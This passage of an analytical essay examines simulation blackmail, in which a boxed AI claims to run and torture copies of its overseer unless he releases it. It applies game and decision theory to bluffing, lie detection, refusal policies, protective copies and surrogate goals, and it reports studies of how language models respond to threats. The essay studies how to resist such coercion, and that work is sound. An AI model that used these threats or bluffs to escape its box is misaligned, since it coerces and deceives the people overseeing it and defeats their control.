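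Ishikawa and Fontanari think the paradox comes from studying only the equilibrium. They simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy anyone they see doing better. Chance eventually leads all the citizens to behave the same way, and all the inspectors too, but the penalty affects whether crime takes over or dies out. Crime usually died out when the penalty was either very large or barely larger than the gain from the crime, and was most likely to take over when the penalty was moderate. If inspectors were extremely rare, the penalty stopped mattering, and the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start. When crime was too rare to make inspection worthwhile, the inspectors gave up, and everyone then turned to crime.

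These results could apply to extortion gangs that copy each other's methods, but hardly to a single AI in a box. The good results for small penalties also depend on every inspected offender being caught. If a check can miss a bluff, a small penalty may leave bluffing profitable however often the target checks.

A target can't check more than every claim, so v can't be above 1. The formula for v therefore works only if d is at least G/(G + L), which is 0.25 in the worked case. If d is 0.2, a bluffer facing a target that always checks still gains an average of 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 3,000 = 200. Only the risk that the target will refuse without checking then deters bluffers.

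The number of bluffers changes abruptly at this point. About 60 of the 900 non-runners bluff when d = 0.26, but about 340 do when d = 0.24, because targets don't start refusing outright until more than three quarters of claims are bluffs. A slight improvement in forgery could therefore cause a large increase in threats, which the earlier number of bluffs wouldn't predict. The size of the penalty does matter here. If L were 9,000, even a check that exposed only one bluff in five would deter people, and only 100 non-runners would bluff.

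The other extreme is a bluffer with nothing to lose, such as an anonymous spammer or an AI whose makers are going to delete it anyway. If L = 0, then G/(G + L) is 1, and only a perfect check could deter the bluffer. It will bluff whenever there is any chance that the target will yield.

An imperfect check may still protect the target from bluffers like these. If all 900 non-runners bluff and d = 0.5, passing the check raises the target's credence from 0.1 to only 0.18. That isn't enough to make it yield, so it should refuse without checking and save the 10. But if d = 0.9, passing the check raises its credence to 0.53. The target then loses 29 on average by checking every claim, compared with 40 by refusing them all. Bluffing is still the right choice for each non-runner, even though nine in ten get nothing.

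So far every bluffer has had the same chance of exposure, but in reality some will know in advance that they can pass the check. Suppose the check is a test of Dave's memories, and 360 of the 900 non-runners have a good enough record of them to pass every time. The test deters the other 540. But even without the test, only 300 could bluff before targets began to refuse every claim, and the 360 who can pass are enough to reach that limit. The target therefore faces as many bluffs as before, now from people who know more about Dave. To reduce bluffing, a check has to test for something that most bluffers can't prepare for.

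### When better lie detection means more lies

Models of cheap talk, and Kartik's models of costly lying, assume that nobody can detect a lie. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) studies a receiver with an imperfect lie detector and finds that deceptive senders sometimes benefit when the detector is very accurate. Several economists have reached conclusions that also cast doubt on whether better detection will make people honest.

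In the main model of *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025), the sender chooses in advance how often to lie, and the lie detector works automatically and costs the receiver nothing. The paper's example is politicians who always want a war and voters who want one only if it is justified. Without fact-checking, the politicians call every justified war good and lie about the others as often as they can while voters are still willing to follow their advice. If fact-checkers catch some of the lies, a claim that survives becomes more believable, which allows the politicians to lie more. As long as detection is weak, they lie so much more that the voters are no better off.

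The same arithmetic applies to the simulation threat. Suppose 100 people truthfully claim to be running simulations of the target, and 900 non-runners could falsely claim the same. Without checks, the target is indifferent between yielding and refusing when 300 of the non-runners bluff. Suppose a free detector then flags half of all bluffs, and bluffers lose nothing when flagged. If 600 non-runners bluff, the detector removes 300 of them, leaving the target with the same 300 false claims and 100 true ones. The target is no better off, because the number of bluffers has doubled. It benefits only when the detection rate d is above 2/3, because by then all 900 non-runners are bluffing and no more can join.

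Above that level, Min and Ederer's sender also starts to lie against its apparent interest. Here, a runner would deny having copies, knowing that the detector will probably flag the denial as a lie and so prove that the copies exist.

When the sender can only partly commit to a plan, a better detector can leave the receiver worse off. In one of Min and Ederer's examples, the receiver starts with a credence of 1/3 in the favourable state and needs 1/2 to act, and the sender's plan binds it only a third of the time. Improving the detector helps the receiver until it catches one lie in four, and then the receiver loses the whole gain. Below that point, the receiver trusts the sender so little that the sender does best by denying the favourable state when it is true and letting the detector expose the lie, which shows the receiver that the state is favourable. Above it, the sender can persuade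 the receiver again, so it goes back to lying as often as it can while still being believed.

Min and Ederer assume that the sender minds exposure only because it affects the receiver's beliefs, so their results fit a bluffer with L = 0 but are a poor guide to a threatener that stands to lose 3,000. Choosing a rate of lying in advance is also more realistic for a gang or a company that controls many AIs than for a single AI, which either bluffs or doesn't.

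Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2018 with a sender who can't commit. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and always wants the receiver to think it is high. When the number is low, the sender lies that it is high, because being caught would leave the sender little worse off than telling the truth. When it is moderate or high, the sender tells the truth, because the receiver would assume that a sender caught lying had a low number. Min and Ederer accept that detection reduces lying in that setting.

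Better checking could discourage threateners that really run some copies from exaggerating the number. A threatener with a thousand copies might like to claim a million. But if a check could show that the claim was false, the target would assume the threatener had no copies at all, so the threatener might do better to claim only a thousand. This reason to avoid exaggerating doesn't apply to a threatener with no copies.

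Sadakane and Tam add that the check should not reveal too much. In their comparison, the receiver does better with a check that shows only whether a claim is a lie than with one that costs the same and reveals the truth. If Dave's expert could count the copies exactly, a threatener caught exaggerating would lose little, because Dave would still learn that there were a thousand. Claiming a million would therefore always be worth trying. If the expert could report only that there weren't a million, Dave would suspect the worst of the threatener, so exaggerating would be riskier.

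Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, shows that when a sender and receiver want nearly the same thing, detection can sometimes make the sender completely honest, even if it catches fewer than half of all lies. If the sender must name an exact number, complete honesty requires a detector that catches either every lie or a middling share of them. A lie may be believed or punished, and lying is riskiest when neither outcome is almost certain. If the detector is very good but imperfect, the sender can predict how the receiver will respond to an exposed lie, and can choose a lie that gets the response it wants. Allowing vague claims removes this problem. But complete honesty is impossible once the sender's preferred action differs from the receiver's by more than a quarter of the whole range, and a blackmailer and its victim are much further apart than that.

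*Truth and Deception* (2026) separates what a speaker loses by saying something false from what they lose by misleading the listener. In its model, communication becomes fully revealing as the loss from false statements shrinks towards zero without reaching it. This also suggests that making speakers lose more by lying need not make their messages more informative. None of these models supports a simple rule that more detection or heavier penalties produce more honesty. For simulation threats, the inspection game suggests that a check reduces bluffing if bluffers have a lot to lose and can't tell whether they will pass.

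### When silence is evidence of a bluff

A target may not need to check a threatener's claim if the threatener can prove it. Economists have studied this kind of proof since the early 1980s under the name disclosure theory. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) credits the basic model to Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom. In that model, the sender can keep quiet or be vague but can't say anything false, because the receiver can verify every message.

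Suppose ten people are selling used cars worth from 1 to 10, and each can show a free certificate of the car's value. If buyers assumed that a car without a certificate had the average value of 5.5, everyone whose car was worth 6 or more would show one. The remaining cars would then average 3, so the owners of cars worth 4 and 5 would show certificates too. The average would fall to 2, then to 1.5, until only the seller of the worst car had a reason to keep quiet. Economists call this process unraveling. Buyers can infer the value of every car, although nobody forced the sellers to reveal it.

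If proof is free and always available, the target of a simulation threat can identify a bluff in one step. A runner will offer proof, because the target would otherwise refuse, so a threatener that offers none must be bluffing. Proof doesn't have to be free for this to work. A runner that expects 1,000 if the target believes it, and almost nothing otherwise, will pay up to 1,000 for proof once its copies are running.

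The inference is weaker if a runner might be unable to prove anything. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes Ronald Dye's 1985 model, in which the sender may have no evidence, and a sender with evidence can pretend to have none. Nobody can prove a lack of evidence, so senders with unfavorable evidence can pass as senders without any, and unraveling stops.

If a runner can produce proof with probability a, and every non-runner bluffs, the share of unproved claims that are true is

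p(1 − a)/(p(1 − a) + 1 − p).

With p = 0.1, a lack of proof lowers the target's credence from 0.1 to 0.05 if half of all runners could have produced proof, and to 0.01 if nine in ten could. The target would refuse anyway. But if three in ten possible threateners are runners, the target would yield when no runner could prove the claim. If half of the runners could prove it, a claim without proof has a 0.18 probability of being true, and the target should refuse. If only a fifth could, the probability is 0.26, and the target should still yield.

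A bluffer will therefore say that proof is impossible. Dave's AI has a good excuse, because it can communicate only through a text terminal. The laboratory could remove that excuse by giving the AI a way to present evidence, and failing to do so would then make the AI's claim less believable. But the AI might use any new channel to escape, so the laboratory has to weigh that risk against what it would learn.

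A cryptographic proof of computation can show that a particular program ran on particular data and produced a particular result, and the target can check it in far less time than it would take to run the program again. The threatener could use one to prove that it had run a given program a million times. The proof wouldn't show that the program was a copy of Dave, or that the copy was conscious, because it establishes only that the program ran, not what the program is. Nor would it show that a refusal will lead to punishment, because it covers only past calculations and the machine can run something else next. To settle that, the target would have to inspect the program that controls the machine and know that the threatener couldn't replace it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes an older hope that AI systems would verify one another's commitments by reading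 each other's source code, or by letting a trusted third party read it, but this assumed designs simple enough for others to understand. As faked proof of life becomes easier to produce, d falls for every check that relies on talking to a copy. If d drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the share of bluffs rises from 0.11 to 0.2, and below 0.25 the check deters nobody.

### True threats in place of bluffs

A reliable check also makes it profitable to run real copies. When nobody can check, targets yield about once in 1,000 times, so a threatener that spends 200 on copies can expect to lose nearly all of it. Once targets believe claims that pass a check, and yield to many others without checking, a threatener that runs the copies always gets 1,000. Its profit is G − cN = 1,000 − 200 = 800, while a bluffer makes nothing on average. Any threatener that can run the required copies for less than 1,000 then has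 a reason to do so.

Suppose 300 of the 900 non-runners have the necessary hardware and information and start running copies, bringing the number of runners to 400. The share of claims that are bluffs is still 0.2, because it depends only on k, d and Y, so there are 100 bluffers and 500 claims. Targets lose an average of 100 per claim, or 50,000 in total, compared with 40,000 before anyone could check. They are worse off even though the check works as intended and only one claim in five is false.

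Targets are better off only if fewer than 220 non-runners switch. Improving the check hardly helps, because the losses now come mostly from true threats. Even if a free, perfect check eliminated bluffs, targets would lose 100 to each of the 400 runners, for the same total of 40,000 they lost before.

These totals also leave out the copies. If 300 new runners each made a million copies, there would be 300 million simulated people who might suffer if any of the originals refused. Bluffs may frighten and cheat people, but they create no copies who could suffer.

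The check also affects what kind of simulations threateners run, since they only need to satisfy the inspector. If the check can't detect consciousness, the target may give in to protect a million simulated people who aren't conscious. A check that could detect it would prevent this, but would also give threateners a reason to make the simulated people conscious.

### Why a target might refuse to look

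If being able to check threats attracts true ones, it may be better to be known as someone who never checks. Wei Dai raised a similar point in the discussion that followed Armstrong's story. Others had been considering an AI that binds itself to carry out its threat and then proves that it is bound. Dai pointed out that most people couldn't follow such a proof, or be sure that it had no deliberate flaw, and that anyone could decline to read it. Dai first saw this as an advantage of being human, but then realised that an AI could also decline, and asked why anyone would bother to verify an opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't make one.

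One reply, mentioned earlier, was that the AI could already have committed itself to punishing anyone who refuses to inspect its code. Dai agreed that someone who believed this should inspect the code, but asked how they could have come to believe it without doing so. The reply works only if the target can learn of the commitment some other way, such as from the AI's designers.

Another participant proposed committing to "running away screaming" from any agent that tried to prove it could simulate him, since he would be in trouble if the proof were good. This policy has some merit because, as in the earlier example of a threatener rewriting its own program, a commitment that the target can't see leaves the threatener much worse off than bluffing. If the AI knows that Dave won't look, it has no reason to bind itself.

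The economist Thomas Schelling had described the general strategy half a century earlier, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He observed that a threat has to reach its victim, so a person who can't receive messages may prevent anyone from threatening them. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home. Schelling even suggested, while admitting the idea was perhaps impractical, that the law could discourage kidnapping by confining all the victim's friends and relatives at once, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to ask for a ransom.

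In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) takes an example from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo plans to execute a prisoner but has no reason to torture him. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for her brother, Angelo demands that she sleep with him. She refuses, and he threatens to torture her brother. Torture became useful to Angelo only when someone arrived who would care about it, so the sister would have done better to stay away. Dave is in a similar position as long as he keeps reading the terminal, because copies of him are useless as hostages unless he can hear about them.

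A threatener has to convey evidence as well as words. Schelling notes that a man can prove he has a loaded gun by showing it, but not just by saying so. A secret ballot protects voters because they can't prove how they voted, even if they want to, so nobody gains by threatening them. A laboratory could similarly forbid the person at the terminal to examine the AI's code or accept a demonstration from it. This would be safer than relying on Dave's willpower, because he might be curious or frightened enough to look.

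The threatener has to know about the rule in time. Schelling advises soldiers facing a riot to look as if no messages are reaching them, because someone who wrongly thinks the soldiers can hear a threat may make one and then have to carry it out. He also warns that "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when a threat arrives from someone already committed to it. If the AI has spent its 200 before it learns that Dave won't check, his refusal has prevented nothing, and a check that costs 10 might then save him from giving up 100 to a bluffer.

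Refusing to look at evidence has other drawbacks. If Dave won't accept evidence, he can't treat the AI's failure to offer any as a sign that it is bluffing. His refusal also does nothing to discourage threateners who would have run copies anyway, out of spite or to predict what he would do. In the worked case, all of the original 100 runners had motives like these. If no others joined them, checking would reduce the targets' total losses by more than two thirds, and a rule against it would be a mistake. A rule against checking makes sense where many threateners could afford real copies and would run them only for the ransom.

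Dave could also choose what to check. Evidence about whether the copies exist can expose a bluff, and is worth having if few threateners can respond to his checking by making real copies. Evidence that the AI has bound itself to punish him can only raise H, the loss he expects from refusing a true threat. Evidence that it hasn't bound itself would help him, but an AI that expected him to look would have bound itself before making the threat.

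## Choosing a response

After all its checks, the target still has to yield or refuse. The simplest way to choose is to compare expected losses. Yielding loses Y = 100. Refusing loses the harm that follows if the claim is true, weighted by the chance that the target is a copy or by its concern for the copies. If every non-runner bluffs, r is 0.1, and a refusal has these expected losses in the worked case:

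| Who suffers after a refusal | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| The target alone, if it is a copy | 40 | 400 |
| All the copies, if the target is the original | 40 | 400 |
| All the copies, because they all choose alike | 40 million | 400 million |

In the table, the target and its copies are assumed to be the only observers, and the target minds a copy's suffering as much as its own. In the first row, which fits Armstrong's story, H is 400 and the target's chance of being a copy is about 0.1 under the self-sampling assumption and 0.99999 under the self-indication assumption. Self-sampling gives 40 again in the second row because the small chance of being the original cancels the large number of victims, as with the leverage penalty.

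In both these rows, a target that follows the self-sampling assumption should refuse, and one that follows the self-indication assumption should yield. These two targets could respond differently even if they agreed completely about the threatener and the evidence. In the third row, the target should yield under either assumption.

A target that can't decide between the two assumptions might average their results. In the first two rows, a target with credence u in self-indication expects to lose 40 + 360u by refusing, which is more than 100 when u is above 1/6. A target that is 80% confident of self-sampling should therefore still yield.

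Dave can also refuse and switch the AI off. His copies share his experience up to the moment he answers, so their torture can start only afterwards, and it takes time. A copy's switch does nothing, but if a copy reaches for it, the original presumably does the same and stops the torture. If he is quick enough to prevent more than three quarters of it, H falls below 100, and in the first row Dave should refuse even if he is certain to be a copy. One reader of Armstrong's story pointed out that the AI could say it had already simulated the whole conversation and treated the copies according to their answers, so the switch would come too late.

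### A policy of refusing

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the right response to Armstrong's story was obviously "I ignore all threats of blackmail, but respond to offers of positive-sum trades". This answer doesn't depend on r or N. He admitted he didn't know how to derive it, because it relied on parts of decision theory that nobody had worked out yet.

In another comment in the same discussion, the writer reasons that because they would always press the reset button, any AI that knew them well enough to simulate them would know the threat was pointless. The AI would then have no reason to make the threat or carry it out. This reasoning is meant to work even if the AI really could run the copies.

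Whether it makes sense to refuse a threat that is certainly true depends on which decision theory the agent uses. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about, given what the agent now believes. Once the message arrives, refusing can't change the fact that it was sent. Refusing loses 400 and yielding loses 100, so a causal reasoner yields. Updateless reasoning ranks policies instead, by how well each would do on average if the agent had adopted it before any message came. The agent then follows the best policy even when doing so looks like a mistake. A policy of refusing can do better than one of yielding because the policy affects how many threats arrive.

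Suppose every threatener is a runner that correctly predicts the target's answer with probability a, and makes the threat only if it predicts that the target will yield. A target that always yields then loses 100a on average, and one that always refuses loses 400(1 − a). Refusing is better if a is above H/(H + Y), which is 0.8. A threatener with perfect copies of the target should easily reach that level, since it can show the message to one copy, at a cost of 0.0002, and see whether it refuses.

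The two theories also differ in how they count the harm of releasing the AI. A copy that presses the release button releases nothing, so a causal reasoner counts this harm only if it is the original. Under the self-indication assumption, Dave's chance of being the original is about 1 in 100,000. Even if releasing the AI would cause a loss of 30 million, he would expect to lose only 300 by pressing the button, compared with 400 by leaving it alone. An updateless reasoner counts the full 30 million, because if everyone in Dave's position presses the button, the original does too. It also counts the harm to all the copies, which could still favour yielding if the AI were certain to make the threat anyway, so the case for refusing depends mainly on deterrence.

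The forum post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes a later version of Yudkowsky's view. He argued that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since it could always behave like one, and nobody gains by threatening a rock. He wrote that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. He made an exception for opponents who want to punish a particular way of making decisions and will accept a loss to do it.

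### Objections to the policy

**The threatener may commit itself first.** A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's story imagined a blackmailer who had already resolved to threaten everyone, regardless of their policy on blackmail. If it met someone committed to refusing, it would carry out the threat, and both would lose. The advantage would seem to go to whoever made their commitment known first. Anyone who expected to blackmail people one day should then announce now that they will ignore all refusal policies.

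The usual reply is that such a commitment is worth making only if enough targets give in. A runner that spends 200 on copies and 300 on punishing them comes out ahead only if more than 5 in 13 targets yield. If most people refuse, the commitment is a bad investment, so refusing protects people partly because it is common. Dave can't make it common by himself, and he can't rely on that protection if everyone else yields.

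Yudkowsky has suggested a softer response to a related problem, in which one person proposes how to share 12 sweets and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. If the proposer keeps seven, the other should accept with a probability just under 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than six and gains nothing by being greedy, but the pair usually still get their sweets. A target could similarly yield to runners just under 20% of the time, which would leave a runner that spends 200 on copies with no expected profit. Against a threatener that goes ahead regardless, the target would lose about 340 on average instead of 400. But bluffers risk almost nothing, so yielding to a fifth of all claims would attract them. This response therefore makes sense only for claims that have passed a check bluffers usually fail.

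**The threatener may predict badly.** An AI that knows Dave only from a text terminal might predict his choice correctly less than 80% of the time. Dave can't make the prediction much more accurate by announcing that he never gives in, because people who would give in have just as much reason to say the same thing.

Bad predictions matter less if the threatener needs copies that match the target, because an AI that can't predict Dave's answer probably can't copy him either. A refusal policy can also deter a runner that isn't certain he will refuse. If it must spend 200 to win 1,000, it has no reason to go ahead once it puts his chance of yielding below 0.2. The remaining danger is threateners that don't think about the target at all. Another participant compared them to a stupid man with a big gun who expects everyone to obey him and shoots when they don't. A refusal policy doesn't deter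 such a threatener, and the target loses 400 each time the threat is true.

A policy of refusing won't stop bluffers, who lose nothing by trying, but they can't do much to a target that refuses. If the policy deters 90 of the 100 runners in the worked case and none of the 900 bluffers, only 10 of the 910 remaining claims are true, and r falls to about 0.011. The ten remaining runners may be unusually spiteful, but even if they were certain to punish a refusal, which would raise H to 1,000, refusing would lose only 11 on average under the self-sampling assumption. A known refuser would therefore also be right to refuse under the plain expected-value rule. This argument doesn't support refusal for a target that follows the self-indication assumption.

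**A threat can be hard to tell from an offer.** Suppose an AI has created a billion people and is torturing them, and it offers to stop if its target gives it something. Yudkowsky's supporters held that the right answer depends on why the AI started. If it did so to pressure the target, the target should refuse. If it enjoys torture and would have done it anyway, stopping is a real concession, and the target can reasonably accept the deal.

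One proposed test for telling blackmail from an offer is to ask what the other party would do if it thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. For example, a bystander might demand $1,000 to help a child in trouble. The demand is blackmail if the bystander would otherwise have helped for free, but it is an offer if the bystander is an AI that cares only about paperclips and would have walked past. The person who proposed the test also saw that a blackmailer could abuse it by making itself crueller in advance, so that its threats would pass as offers. Yudkowsky replied to a similar worry that one has to ask why the other party acquired its tastes, even if it did so a billion years ago.

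*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* doubts that there is a clear "default" for judging what someone does. Once bargaining has begun, what would have happened without it is no longer possible, and the payoffs alone don't show which outcome was the default. Without a baseline, merely refraining from harm, such as not blowing up your car, looks like charity. The post suggests that "blackmail" is simply the feeling that you shouldn't cooperate, which your mind produces for reasons you can't see. If so, a rule against giving in to blackmail leaves the hardest part of the decision to intuition.

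This matters a great deal for simulation threats, because most real runners must have some motive other than the threat. If a runner made its copies to predict Dave and would torture them only to influence him, the torture is a threat and he should refuse. If the runner is a sadist that was going to torture them anyway, Yudkowsky's policy allows Dave to bargain. A bluffer can then claim to be a sadist. To prevent this, Dave would have to demand evidence before accepting an offer as well, or refuse any deal that depends on copies he can't check.

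### Protective copies

Elga accepted that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, but he wasn't comfortable with the conclusion, because Dr. Evil could have prepared for the threat by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. When the Philosophy Defense Force's letter arrived, he would have thought he was probably one of those brains and refused to surrender.

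A referee objected that Dr. Evil knows about the brains only because he remembers making them, and that if he trusts this memory, he should also trust that he made the brains and so isn't one of them. Elga replied that someone with this memory can trust it as a record of what Dr. Evil did without trusting that he is Dr. Evil.

The Force could respond by making thousands of duplicates and threatening to torture any that did not surrender, and Dr. Evil could then make millions of brains. Elga called this a "brain race" and disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on it.

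The worked case shows how the race would go if both sides' copies were certain to exist and both sides carried out their punishments. Whoever is tortured loses 400, and yielding loses a further 100.

| Move | Threatener's copies | Target's protective copies | Loss from refusing | Loss from yielding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener starts | 1 million | 0 | 400 | 100 | yield |
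| Target matches | 1 million | 1 million | 200 | 300 | refuse |
| Threatener doubles | 2 million | 1 million | 267 | 233 | yield |
| Target matches | 2 million | 2 million | 200 | 300 | refuse |
| Threatener doubles | 4 million | 2 million | 267 | 233 | yield |

By the last line, the threatener has spent 800 on copies. If the target matches it again, doubling to 8 million would take another 800. That is still less than the prize of 1,000, and the first 800 can't be recovered, so the threatener continues and ends up spending 1,600 to win 1,000. It would have done better not to start, but at each step it does better to continue than to stop, and the target has the same problem.

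Bluffing makes the race worse for the target. The target's protective copies work only if the target believes they exist, so it has to make them, while the threatener can simply claim to have made more. The target and all the copies have the same experiences and will presumably make the same choice. If they yield, the target's machines torture the protective copies, and if they refuse, the threatener tortures its own copies. Dr. Evil might not mind this, but most people would have a strong moral reason not to defend themselves by putting copies at risk of torture.

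A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's story proposed protective copies that are rewarded instead. Dave would commit to asking a future superintelligent AI to simulate his conversation on a huge scale, using a good part of a galaxy's resources. Every copy that refused to open the box would get a surprise party, followed by a blissful life. A boxed AI about a metre across couldn't run as many copies, so someone in Dave's position would be much more likely to be in one of the friendly simulations than in one of the AI's.

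This could help a target that follows the self-indication assumption, even if it doubts the promise. Suppose Dave would simulate a billion copies, but there is only a 1% chance that he gets the opportunity and keeps his word. The expected number of rewarded copies is then 10 million, compared with 100,000 in the AI's power (a million times r = 0.1). His chance of being in the AI's power falls from almost 1 to about 0.01, so he expects to lose about 4 by refusing, before counting the reward.

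But the plan has weaknesses. One reader pointed out that the promise would mean nothing unless somebody eventually released an AI. The proposer conceded that the plan wouldn't reassure people who think suffering matters far more than happiness. The boxed AI could also make a matching promise about what it would do after escaping, which would restart the race with promises instead of copies. Another participant, who had threatened to save the AI's memory and take revenge on it years later, expected this kind of contest to end only at the limit of what human psychology could bear.

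### Surrogate goals

A target might instead accept that some threats will come and try to make them harmless if carried out. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an AI agent so that people will threaten that goal instead of what the owner values. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make business decisions for him. Alice may threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless it leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to mind Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as it minds the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

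Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. If she does, she is no worse off than before, whereas a policy of never giving in would take away her gains. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how likely Alice is to make a threat. But in the simplest version, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The researchers suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful kind, although they didn't test this.

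Researchers tried several ways of giving language models a surrogate goal. The simplest was to explain the idea in a prompt. Another was to fine-tune a model (train it further) on examples of the desired responses. In a three-step method, the model first decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites it as an ordinary threat, then answers the rewritten version in a new conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. They also fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

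They tested these methods on 101 scenarios, written with GPT-4 and corrected by hand. Each scenario included an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. Fine-tuning came closest to making models respond the same way to the two serious threats. The three-step method was almost as good, and the simple prompt was much worse.

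The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn without anybody making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the simple prompt changed them by more than 10 points in models that didn't reason step by step.

The experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 declined to rewrite the threat so often that the researchers had results for only 55 scenarios. The researchers expect the method to be harder to apply where a threat affects other people or the target can take countermeasures.

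For a simulation threat, the surrogate might be wasted computing time. A laboratory could build an agent that minds a threatener running a million meaningless programs as much as one torturing a million copies. If the agent refused, the threatener could use its 300 units of computing on the meaningless programs, and nobody would suffer. The agent would find the demand no easier to resist and would still lose 100 whenever it yielded. This also wouldn't help Dave, who can't decide to care about meaningless programs as much as torture.

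In preliminary tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models seemed never to give in to threats, while others, including strong ones, gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers had to write longer prompts to get responses varied enough to study. An AI agent that receives a simulation threat could therefore start out close to always refusing, or ready to give in to almost any threat.

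More recent models rarely back down in a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model announced an intended move and privately chose its actual one. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%).

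The models judged threats largely by whether the opponent had carried out earlier ones. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to follow through, so its opponents learned to discount them. But in games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive, and Gemini twice dismissed its nuclear warnings as bluffs shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked. Payne's models could see what their opponents did each turn, but a target that never learns whether a simulation threat was true has no such record to rely on or be misled by.

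### Mistakes in each direction

Some mistakes make a target too willing to yield. The most tempting is to treat the claimed number of copies as evidence that they exist, even though a bluffer can claim any number. A target that follows the self-indication assumption has a reason to count copies, but it still has to consider how many threateners could run that many.

A threat also feels more real if the AI describes the room where its copies of Dave are waiting and what it will do to them first. But the detailed story can't be more probable than the bare claim, because the details have to be true as well. If the bare claim has a 0.1 chance of being true and half of all runners would have such a room, the whole story has a 0.05 chance. The description is also no harder for a bluffer to write.

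Other mistakes make a target too willing to refuse. One is to think that a copy's answer doesn't matter because a copy can't let the AI out, as several people who discussed Armstrong's story argued. The AI has threatened to punish copies for their answers, so a copy that refuses could lose 400 whether or not its button works. Another person wrongly reasoned that if he were in the AI's power, it would already be torturing him, since that would be the quickest way to make him give in. The absence of torture so far is very weak evidence of being the original, because the AI gains nothing when a copy gives in and can't torture one early without spoiling the match with the original.

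The target can also mistake a justified doubt for certainty that the claim is false. A credence of 0.1 justifies refusing a demand that would lose the target 100, but under the self-sampling assumption refusing still has an expected loss of 40. If the threatener lowers its demand so that yielding loses only 30, the plain expected-value rule favours yielding. A target that has rounded 0.1 down to zero won't notice this change. A target with a refusal policy will still refuse, because giving in to small demands would lead to more of them.
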